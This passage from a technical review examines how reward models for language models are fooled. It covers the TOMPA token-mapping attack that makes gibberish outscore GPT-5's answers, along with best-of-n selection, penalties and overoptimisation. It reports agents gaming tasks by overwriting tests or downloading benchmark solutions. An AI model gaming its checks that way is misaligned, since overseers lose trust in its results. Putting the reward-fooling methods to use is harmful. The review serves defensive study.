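Here the average is −2 and the standard deviation is 3, so the last response gets (3 + 2) / 3 = 1.67. The program then updates the attacking model to make "ran ran home" more likely and the other three less likely. The update uses the words the model wrote, not the converted text. The mapping never changes, so over many rounds the model learns which of its words turn into high-scoring gibberish.

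TOMPA sets the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy to zero. It converts the mapped tokens to plain text before scoring, so the scores apply to text that another program could tokenize again.

The researchers tried two mappings. In the first, a random permutation, they shuffled the vocabulary once but left special tokens in place. In the second, which they call identity mapping, the attacking model and the reward model have different vocabularies, and the program keeps each token's number but looks it up in the other model's vocabulary. Number 5,000 might be part of an English word in one vocabulary and a piece of code in the other, so a sensible response turns into nonsense without any shuffling.

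### Scores for gibberish and for GPT-5's answers

The main target was the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The researchers trained each attacking model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and tested it on 100 other prompts, with eight responses to each. They compared every response with an answer from GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. They repeated the test on a reward model from the same family built on Qwen3-8B.

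| Text | Llama-based model: average score | Llama-based model: beats GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Qwen-based model: beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0.0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random permutation | 43.78 | 100.0% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

All 800 responses from the random permutation beat GPT-5's answers with the Llama-based model. With the Qwen-based model, 743 did, and at least one of the eight responses to each prompt beat GPT-5's answer on 94 of the 100 prompts.

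One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning text for the Llama-based model repeats "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The margins were narrower with the Qwen-based model. On the same prompt, a similar jumble scored 15.56 and GPT-5's story scored 14.38.

This is much stronger evidence about gibberish than the other tests provide. No part of these texts answers the prompt, and a reader would reject them at once. The comparison text is a good answer, not just one that beat a few rejected answers. The attack also worked with two mappings and two underlying language models.

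With identity mapping, some of Qwen's token numbers are too high for Llama's shorter list, and the program replaces all of them with the last token on that list. This is probably why a reserved placeholder token appears repeatedly in the published example. Ordinary text doesn't contain such tokens, and a system that strips them out might defeat this version of the attack. The random permutation scored even higher without this source of placeholders, so they can't fully explain the high scores.

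### What the random tokens rule out

Text does not get a high score from the reward model just by being strange or long. In the random-token control, each of the 800 texts had 2,048 tokens drawn at random, the maximum length of an attack, and the Llama-based model scored none of them above GPT-5's answer.

The mapping alone doesn't produce high scores either. Before training, the texts from the random permutation scored −18.15 on average, far below even the random tokens, and only nine of 800 outscored GPT-5's answers. The mapping stayed the same, so the rise to 43.78 came from training the attacking model.

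But the control doesn't show which feature of the gibberish raises the score. TOMPA's texts repeat the same fragments many times, while random tokens hardly repeat. A better control would repeat a few random fragments up to the same length. If those texts also scored well, repetition in general would raise the score, and an attacker could exploit that without training anything. If they scored badly, the particular fragments would matter.

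The researchers examined the effect of length using identity mapping on the Llama-based model. They truncated the responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and the scores of longer ones fluctuated around modest positive values. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's 17.48, but above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

They conclude that the extreme score depends on length. It may, but cutting a response short also removes its ending. The score usually comes from the vector at the last token, and the training had rewarded only complete responses. The last 256 tokens might therefore contain something that raises the score almost regardless of what comes before. Cutting tokens from the beginning instead would help distinguish the two explanations.

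If the jump in score depends on length, anyone running a real system could block these texts by limiting responses to 1,000 tokens. The attack might still work, since someone could train a new attacking model under that limit. The researchers report the length test for only one of their four combinations of mapping and reward model, so the others may not show the same jump.

TOMPA measures only scores. The researchers didn't put the gibberish into a best-of-n pool with real answers or train an ordinary policy on either of the fooled reward models. The attacking model learned to earn high scores, but only with a program that replaced its tokens before scoring. An ordinary policy has no such program, so it would have to write the gibberish itself to earn the same scores.

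## Checking whether best-of-n selection returns the fooled candidate

The Llama-based reward model gave TOMPA's best gibberish an average score of 43.78 and GPT-5's answers an average of 17.48. A best-of-n system with both in its pool would return the gibberish, so the fooled score changes the output only if such text gets into the pool. That could happen if an outsider can add it, if the policy generates it by extreme luck, or if the policy generates something like it fairly often.

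A brief literature search found no experiment that adds adversarial text to a best-of-n pool and records which candidate is selected. The available evidence consists of published scores, theorems about selection, and experiments in which best-of-n selects a policy's own flawed answers.

### Pools that accept outside text

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* compares each piece of gibberish with a single GPT-5 answer, and some other answer in a larger pool might score higher than the gibberish.

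With the Llama-based model, this probably makes little difference. If the scores of ordinary answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 15 will be about 1.7 standard deviations above their average. The standard deviation would have to be about 15 points for that answer to close a gap of 26.3 points. The gibberish also scored very consistently, since the lowest of the eight texts for each prompt averaged 42.78 and the highest 44.54.

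The result for the Qwen-based model is less clear, since 92.9% of the gibberish texts beat GPT-5's answer. A text must beat that answer to win a pool containing it, so at most 92.9% of them could win, and adding more good answers can lower that share but not raise it.

A tester could run the missing experiment by generating 15 answers to each prompt, adding one piece of gibberish, scoring all 16, and counting how often the gibberish ranks first. This would require no training if the gibberish already exists. The most useful figure to report is the score gap between the gibberish and the best ordinary answer, because it shows how much higher an answer from a larger pool would have to score to beat the gibberish.

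Some real candidate pools contain text from several sources. PRISM, a dataset that Liu, Shi and Sun use as their running example, collects human feedback on answers from many language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma and GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa. In PRISM, people chose the better answer. A service that used a reward model to choose instead would accept candidates from models its developer doesn't control.

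Retrieval systems also choose among texts that other people wrote. Humeau and colleagues' reply selectors pick from lines in a collection of conversations, and search rankers pick from pages that almost anyone can publish. Neither is strictly best-of-n selection, but both also put the highest-scoring text first.

An outsider who can get a string into the prompt, for example through a document that a user pastes in, might also get it into the candidate pool, because the policy may copy part of the document into an answer. This is an inference from how policies behave, and a tester would need to measure how often the copying happens. Bukharin and colleagues found that one Skywork reward model could give high scores to responses that merely repeat the prompt.

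### The limit when the policy writes every candidate

If all the candidates come from the policy, there is a simple limit on how much selection can favour any one text. Let p be the probability that the policy writes the gibberish g in response to the prompt. Best-of-n can return g only if at least one of the n draws is g. Each draw has probability p of being g, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So

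P(system returns g) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

This limit doesn't depend on g's score. Even if a reward model gave g a score of a million, the system would return it at most n times as often as the policy writes it. If p is one in a billion and n is 64, the probability of returning g is below 6.4 in 100 million. A service that answered 100 million prompts with those odds would return g about six times on average, compared with about 0.1 times without selection.

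The policy's chance of generating most gibberish found by a search is far below one in a billion. If it gives each of 20 tokens a probability of one in 1,000, the whole string has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. A tester with access to the policy can calculate this by running it on the string and adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens. Many systems also draw each token only from the most probable ones, for example those that together make up 95% of the probability, so a string with even one token outside that group can never be sampled.

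A single string may be the wrong thing to test, however, because a reward model could overrate a vast number of different strings. The proof also works for a set of texts, with p as the probability that the policy writes anything in the set. That probability is harder to calculate, but a tester can estimate it by sampling. If 10,000 sampled responses contain no gibberish, the true rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, so best-of-64 would return gibberish at most about 1.9% of the time. This bound is much weaker than 6.4 in 100 million, but it covers strings nobody has thought to look for.

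The limit np is close to the true probability only for texts at the very top of the ranking. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability, on the assumption that no two texts have the same score:

P(system returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

The system returns y when at least one of the n draws is y and none scores higher. The probability of this is F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the probability that one draw scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. Suppose n is 16 and the policy produces a certain text 1% of the time. If that text has the highest possible score, F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.99, and the system returns it 15% of the time. If it falls in the middle of the ranking, F is 0.505 and F⁻ is 0.495, and the system returns it about five times in a million.

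Researchers often summarise the effect of selection with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log[πₙ(y)/π(y)] over the texts that best-of-n returns, where π is the policy and πₙ is the distribution after selection. Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The limit on the divergence is 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The formula is not exact, although earlier papers treated it as exact. If a policy has only two possible answers and writes each half the time, selection can at most return the better one every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same text twice in n draws, as with most long answers.

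A low divergence does not mean that selection is safe. Suppose a policy writes flawed text 1% of the time and selection raises this to 47%. That change alone requires a divergence of only about 1.5, less than half of what the formula allows at n = 64. To measure a particular kind of bad text, a tester should count how often it appears in the selected outputs.

### Flaws that the policy already has

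The 47% comes from a policy that sometimes writes flawed text. If each sample is flawed with probability p, and the reward model always ranks a flawed sample first, best-of-n returns a flawed sample with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the policy writes it | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40.1% |
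| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

A flaw that a developer would hardly notice in single responses can dominate the output of best-of-n selection. The flaw is more likely to be a loop of repeated text, stray formatting, or one of the stock openings that Zhao and colleagues' judge accepted as correct answers. It is unlikely to be the kind of gibberish that a gradient search finds.

The figures change if the reward model ranks even a few good answers above the flawed ones. Suppose true quality rises steadily with the reward, from 0 for the lowest-scoring text to 1 for the highest, except that texts between the 98th and 99th percentiles are worthless. The policy still writes a flawed text 1% of the time, but the best 1% of its answers score higher than the flawed ones.

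| n | Share of outputs that are flawed | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.49 |
| 11 | 9.5% | 0.82 |
| 64 | 25.1% | 0.74 |
| 512 | 0.6% | 0.99 |

Quality rises, falls and then rises again as n increases. At n = 64, the highest-scoring draw is often in the flawed band. At n = 512, the pool nearly always contains a good answer that scores above that band.

This example contradicts a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025). They study the hacking threshold, the point beyond which more selection keeps raising the reward model's score but lowers true quality. According to their theorem, the curve of true quality against n changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of quality, but the curve in the table changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the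 reward rises, for instance if it improves up to some score and gets worse above it.

With that restriction, quality can follow four patterns as n increases: it can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking inevitable in the theorem's title, but quality never declines in the first pattern.

Their mathematics also shows which responses decide the matter. Let u be a response's percentile in the reward model's ranking of the policy's own output, from 0 to 1, and let q(u) be its true quality. The highest of n draws has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average quality after selection is

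Q(n) = ∫ q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

Raising n slightly makes responses above the reward percentile e^(−1/n) more likely to be selected and those below it less likely. The responses that gain are the top 6% at n = 16 and the top 1.6% at n = 64. A reward model's accuracy on average responses is therefore little help in judging whether a large n is safe. A tester who wants to use n = 64 could draw a few thousand responses to a prompt, sort them by reward, and read the top 1% or 2%.

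*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the factor of n to limit the reward model's error rate on best-of-n winners. If the reward model misorders a fraction ε of pairs drawn from the policy, it misorders at most a fraction nε of pairs that include a best-of-n winner. An error rate of 1% could therefore become 16% at n = 16. At n = 100 the limit is 100%, so it no longer rules out any error rate. The real error rate may be much lower, but a tester can't assume so without checking the winners.

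### Measured declines in quality

In the first of two tests of their ideas, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and constructed a "true" reward that matched the reward model's score except among the top-scoring responses, where it fell as the score rose. True reward rose and then fell as n grew, which the construction more or less guaranteed.

In the second test, the researchers trained small reward models with 44 million parameters on preferences from a larger one, whose scores served as the measure of true quality. They used 10,000 to 80,000 training pairs, and in half the runs they added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between people. Each reward model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs true reward peaked and then declined. In others it declined from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. The larger model that measured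 true reward could have had flaws of its own.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment that also had 25% label noise, about the level of disagreement in real preference data. In that experiment, best-of-n got worse once n was above 16.

Tests with checkable answers give firmer evidence. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, answer questions with known solutions. They used OASST, an open reward model, to choose among up to 512 responses. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On MATH-500, a harder set, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. Accuracy fell most on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks, from 17.3% to 1.7%. GSM8K accuracy also declined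 with the two smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models they tried.

The output changed in these cases, since the system returned wrong answers at n = 512 where a smaller pool would have given right ones. But the winning answers were readable. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 worked through the problem in numbered steps, but it calculated Raymond's amount as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's, so it got the difference between Raymond and David wrong.

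*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found the same pattern on GSM8K with three policies and a version of the same reward model. The score kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell, so nobody could have found the best n from the score alone. All of these tests used fairly weak reward models, and a better one might move the peak to a much larger n or remove it.

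### Agents that select each action

Selection can also happen many times within one task. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested agents that solve programming and system administration tasks by typing commands. At each turn, one language model proposed four or eight actions and a stronger one picked which to carry out. They tested two proposing models. The pass rate with the larger one rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and 76.7% with eight. With the smaller one, it rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four and 55.2% with eight.

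The researchers worried that a model told to pick the candidate that makes the most progress might favour cheating, such as editing the tests or copying a published solution. They had another language model inspect all 2,300 successful attempts from their own runs on 89 tasks, and it flagged 17. It flagged 0.9% of successful attempts without selection and 0.7% with it. Nine of the flagged attempts came from runs with four candidates and four from runs with eight, so cheating did not increase with the size of the pool.

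The low count is more informative because the agents chose between candidates so often. Suppose that 1% of the proposed actions were shortcuts and the selector always preferred them. With four candidates at each of 40 turns, about 80% of attempts would contain at least one shortcut. The low count therefore means that either the proposing models rarely suggested cheating or the selectors did not consistently favour it.

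In one attempt at an ambiguous task, the selector chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, on the grounds that the code probably defined the expected answer. Over the next few turns, it picked the actions that downloaded the code and read the solution.

This study provides little evidence about fooled reward models. The selectors compared the proposed actions and gave reasons instead of scoring each action separately, and nobody tried to deceive them. The inspecting model was also a version of one of the two selectors, so it and that selector might overlook the same kinds of cheating.

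### Soft best-of-n

Several researchers have changed the selection rule so that the highest score no longer wins automatically. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes choosing at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to win:

P(system returns yᵢ) = exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ)

Here rᵢ is the score of candidate i, and λ is a temperature. A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives every candidate the same chance. Khalaf and colleagues use λ for the inverse temperature and write exp(λrᵢ), so copying a very small or very large λ from one paper to the other would have nearly the opposite effect.

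Take a pool with 15 ordinary answers that each score 17.5 and one piece of gibberish that scores 43.8. With λ at 10, each candidate's weight is exp(0.1 × score). The gibberish has exp(2.63), or 13.9, times the weight of an ordinary answer, and it wins

13.9 / (13.9 + 15) = 48%

of the time. That is much better than 100%, but it would still ruin the product. Raising λ to 100 lowers the figure to 8%. No setting can get it below one in 16, because the rule never gives the highest-scoring candidate less than an equal share.

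Randomness also makes the system worse at choosing among good answers. When λ is 10 and the system chooses between an answer that scores 20 and one that scores 15, it picks the better one only 62% of the time. When λ is 100, that falls to nearly 50%.

The rule helps more when the policy itself occasionally produces the flawed text. If the policy writes a text scoring 43.8 just 1% of the time, and its other answers score 17.5, soft best-of-64 with λ at 10 returns the flawed text about 11% of the time, compared with 47% for ordinary best-of-64. The rate stays below about 12% however large n gets, because soft best-of-n approaches a fixed distribution in which each text's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence from that distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

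That guarantee assumes the policy wrote every candidate. The formula doesn't include the text's own probability, because improbable texts rarely appear in a normal pool. If an outsider adds one, the rule treats it the same as a text the policy drew.

In Khalaf and colleagues' constructed test, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50, even when the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of responses. Choosing λ well requires a sample of responses with true quality scores, which developers could get from people or a stronger model. The sample won't include attacks that appear after calibration.

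### Regularised best-of-n

Another approach subtracts a penalty from each score for being unlike the policy's usual output. Ichihara and colleagues analyse two versions. The first uses the KL divergence, which for a single text comes down to its log-probability, so the system returns the candidate with the highest value of

r(x, y) + β log π(y|x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike soft best-of-n, this rule takes account of how unlikely the policy was to write an added text.

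Suppose an ordinary answer has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −200, while the gibberish has 2,048 tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000, and so a log-probability of about −14,100. With β at only 0.002, the gibberish's score drops from 43.8 to 15.5 and the ordinary answer's from 17.5 to 17.1, so the ordinary answer wins.

Repetitive gibberish is harder to stop, because a language model soon assigns high probability to the repeated text. If each token had an average probability of 0.5, the total log-probability would be about −1,420, and β would have to be about 0.022. At that strength, an ordinary answer loses more than four points for every extra 200 tokens, so selection would start to favor short answers.

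The penalty can help a flawed text that the policy writes often. A stock phrase with a probability of 1% has a log-probability of −4.6, so the penalty takes almost nothing from its score, but it takes far more from a good 200-token answer whose exact wording the policy would hardly ever repeat. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which introduced this family of methods, found that in most cases the KL penalty did not improve on ordinary best-of-n.

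The second version measures how different a candidate is from the rest of the pool. It turns each text into a vector and returns the candidate with the highest value of

r(x, y) − β × (1/n) Σ [1 − cos(y, yⱼ)]

where cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. This approximates the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into another. The penalty can never exceed 2β, so a text with a large enough lead in score wins however strange it is. If the gibberish had a distance of 1 from every ordinary answer, and the ordinary answers had distances of 0.3 from one another, β would have to be about 43 to overcome a lead of 26.3 points in a pool of 16. The method also relies on most of the pool being good. An outsider who could add ten similar pieces of gibberish would make gibberish the norm.

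Ichihara and colleagues show that a randomised form of the KL version gives the best guaranteed result if the reward model's errors stay within a limit, under which it can overrate a text of probability p by at most β log(1/p). With β at 1, the maximum is 20.7 points for a text with a probability of one in a billion, and higher for rarer texts. This increase matches the idea that scores are least reliable on text the policy seldom writes.

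On two sets of prompts for chat assistants, the randomised methods beat many of the alternatives. A simpler rule that adjusts the score for response length did as well or better, so part of the randomised methods' benefit may come from correcting a bias towards long answers. These experiments used the policy's own responses, so they don't show how any of the rules would handle gibberish from another source.

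Sriraman and Block propose drawing n responses, keeping the top n/M by score, and returning one of those at random. This rule needs neither probabilities nor distances. No text can become more than about M times as likely as it was before selection, however large n is. The table compares this rule with the others, using the same invented scores as before and M = 4.

| Selection rule | Gibberish added to 15 ordinary answers | Flawed text that the policy writes 1% of the time, n = 64 |
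|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 47% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 10 | 48% | 11% |
| Random choice from the top quarter | 25% | 4% |

Sriraman and Block's rule selects less strongly than ordinary best-of-n. By the reward model's scores, a response from the top quarter beats a single draw 87.5% of the time, while the winner of an ordinary best-of-64 does so up to 98.5% of the time. Sriraman and Block prove that their rule's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows, but they expect developers to keep using ordinary best-of-n where that doesn't matter.

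Sriraman and Block's results also conflict in part with those of Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), who prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that ordinary best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable quality even with a well-chosen n. Huang and colleagues propose a more complicated rule that randomly accepts or rejects candidates so that the output never moves too far from the policy. Both results are correct, because Huang and colleagues measure average true quality, while Sriraman and Block measure how often the output beats another response. A win rate counts a page of gibberish and a slightly weaker answer as the same loss. For a system that might return gibberish, average quality is more informative, provided that the quality scale treats gibberish as much worse.

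### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues criticise rules like Huang's for penalising all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones. Their alternative, which they call caution, lowers a response's score according to how unfamiliar it looks to the reward model:

cautious score = r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

T is the vector that an intermediate layer of the reward model produces for the prompt and response. P is a prediction of that vector by a second, usually smaller network trained on the policy's typical responses. The second network should predict well on responses like those it trained on and badly on others, so a large error is a sign that the score may be unreliable.

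Suppose response A has a score of 2.0 and a prediction error of 1.8, and response B has a score of 1.2 and an error of 0.3. With λ at 0.8, the combined score (the score minus λ times the error) is 0.56 for A and 0.96 for B, so the system returns B. The laundry answer the reward model ranked first fell to 996th out of 1,000 under the combined score.

Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K and tested it on all three sets of questions. The table gives accuracy at n = 512.

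| What the system selects on | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. According to the paper's text, accuracy kept improving with n, but its results table shows a small drop from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1%. On the other two sets, the reward model's scores were so unreliable that the system did best when it ignored them completely, so the method's success there can't be attributed to better use of the reward.

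Yu and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty, λ, defined for this test as the share of weight on familiarity, with the rest on the reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 rose from 72.5% with λ at 0.2 to 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. When the second network instead learned to predict the output of a random network, the best result was only 74.9%, so the reward model's internal vectors carry useful information about which responses are unusual.

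The larger versions of the second network were not better detectors. They had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones on average but led to slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well.

Caution might work well against gibberish, since the second network would never have trained on any. But the penalty would have to outweigh a 26-point lead. Caution was also tested only on answers that the policy wrote. A flawed answer that the policy writes often could count as familiar and keep its high score.

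*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models with adjusted weights and changes the policy's temperature. It reports less reward hacking in mathematics and in questions about images. Combining models could help against gibberish that fools only one of them, if the others score it low enough. If the fooled model has half the weight and puts the string 26 points ahead, the weighted average of the others must put it at least 26 points behind.

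## Checking whether training on a fooled reward model changes the trained model

Best-of-64 sampling returns a text at most 64 times as often as the policy generates it, however high the text scores. Training on the same scores has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one.

Suppose a developer trains a policy to imitate its own best-of-4 outputs perfectly, then repeats this with the new policy. The original policy writes a certain flawed text 0.1% of the time, and the reward model always ranks that text first.

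| Rounds of training | How often the policy writes the flawed text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 22.6% |
| 5 | 64.1% |
| 6 | 98.3% |

After six rounds, the flawed text is as common as it would be with best-of-4,096 sampling from the original policy, although each round compared at most four answers. Reinforcement learning usually changes the probabilities in smaller steps, but the steps compound in the same way.

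Gupta and Joshi describe a real case in programming, where the policy could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded it. Six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts.

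Training can't reward a text that the policy never writes. A run of 1,000 updates with 512 responses each produces 512,000 responses, so a text with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.05% chance of appearing. But the policy changes during the run, and a text that was very unlikely at the start may become likely after the policy learns to write similar texts.

### How much the penalty prevents

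With the penalty from the first section, and averaged over the policy's responses to one prompt, the training objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the original policy, and β again weights the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence between the two policies. The policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

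where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second subtracts β times the divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match. So π* is the policy that maximizes the objective. Soft best-of-n approaches this same distribution as n grows.

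Suppose all ordinary answers to a prompt have the same score and one piece of gibberish scores higher. If the original policy writes the gibberish with probability p, the gibberish makes up half of the optimal policy's output when it outscores the ordinary answers by β log[(1 − p)/p].

| Original probability of the gibberish | Lead needed at β = 1 | Lead needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.46 |
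| One in a billion | 20.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 tokens, each one in 1,000 | 138 | 13.8 |
| 2,048 tokens, each one in 1,000 | 14,147 | 1,415 |

TOMPA's best gibberish scored 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers on average. With β at 0.1 and that lead, the optimal policy would write almost nothing but the gibberish, even if it were a 20-token string with an original probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. For a 2,048-token string with the same average probability per token, β would have to be below 0.002. The optimal policy also favours the highest-scoring real answers, so gibberish would need a larger lead over the average answer than the table gives.

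Training may never reach the optimal policy. At β = 0.1, the 20-token string could dominate the optimal policy, but the policy being trained would almost certainly never write the string and so never receive its reward. The formula is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of rare gibberish, and is more useful for flaws the policy already has.

The penalty does little about those flaws. A policy that always writes a text with an original probability of 1% diverges from the original policy by only log 100, or about 4.6. *ARMOR* (2026) found the same weakness in experiments. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the measured divergence, but the policy could still end up writing little besides a few shortcuts that the original policy already used.

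Some developers now leave the penalty out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large training runs that succeeded without it, including one that used rule-based rewards. It also points out that a penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct a wrong score. When β is zero, the optimal policy writes only the highest-scoring text that the original policy could write, however improbable that text was. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that training can then collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

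### The summaries of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues published an early example of too much training on a reward model. They trained a range of policies on one reward model, using different values of β, and had people compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

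One policy reached a divergence of 250. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summary of a post about a broken fridge includes "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". The misspelling "postponees" recurs in summaries of unrelated posts, as do "negatively effecting" and "pls halp".

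These summaries are badly written, but they aren't gibberish in the sense used here, because a reader can still tell what each post was about, and the researchers say the summaries convey the rough gist. They do show that training changed the output, since the original policy would hardly ever have written them. In a summary of about 50 tokens, a divergence of 250 means the trained policy made each token roughly 150 times as likely as before. Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to reach the same divergence.

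A later version of the reward model had a bias that could have encouraged this, if the earlier version shared it. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the later version with 6.7 billion parameters scored the improved summary higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators chose it 76.4% of the time. The researchers' main policies also learned to write longer summaries, though people still liked those summaries after the researchers adjusted for length.

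### How true reward rises and falls

Measuring the decline precisely takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

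With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. As an invented example, let a be 1 and b be 0.25 for best-of-n. True reward then peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes an n of about 150. It returns to its starting value at a divergence of 16. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, true reward falls more slowly because log d grows more slowly than d. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

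Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of over-optimisation in both methods. At equal scores from the small reward model, their curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true reward.

The penalty did not help much. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most runs. When they varied it, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that more preference data raised true reward and reduced over-optimisation, although *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* cites their work for the opposite claim.

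Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses, K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p at its maximum of 1, 300,000 comparisons give a logarithm of 13.3, so allowing a divergence above 13.3 doesn't raise the limit. Ten times fewer comparisons lower the maximum gain by only about 9%.

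Stiennon and colleagues' divergence of 250 is far more than their 64,832 published comparisons could justify under this formula. But the formula comes from a model in which comparing two responses reveals nothing about similar ones, whereas a real reward model generalises. Aouad and colleagues' experiments, with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, closely matched the predicted pattern. They covered only best-of-n and a method that reweights responses, so they don't show how a policy trained by reinforcement learning would behave.

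These curves don't show what the text looked like. A fall in true reward could come from gibberish, padding or confident mistakes, and it doesn't prove that a reward model caused it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results well.

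### Swapping the reward model

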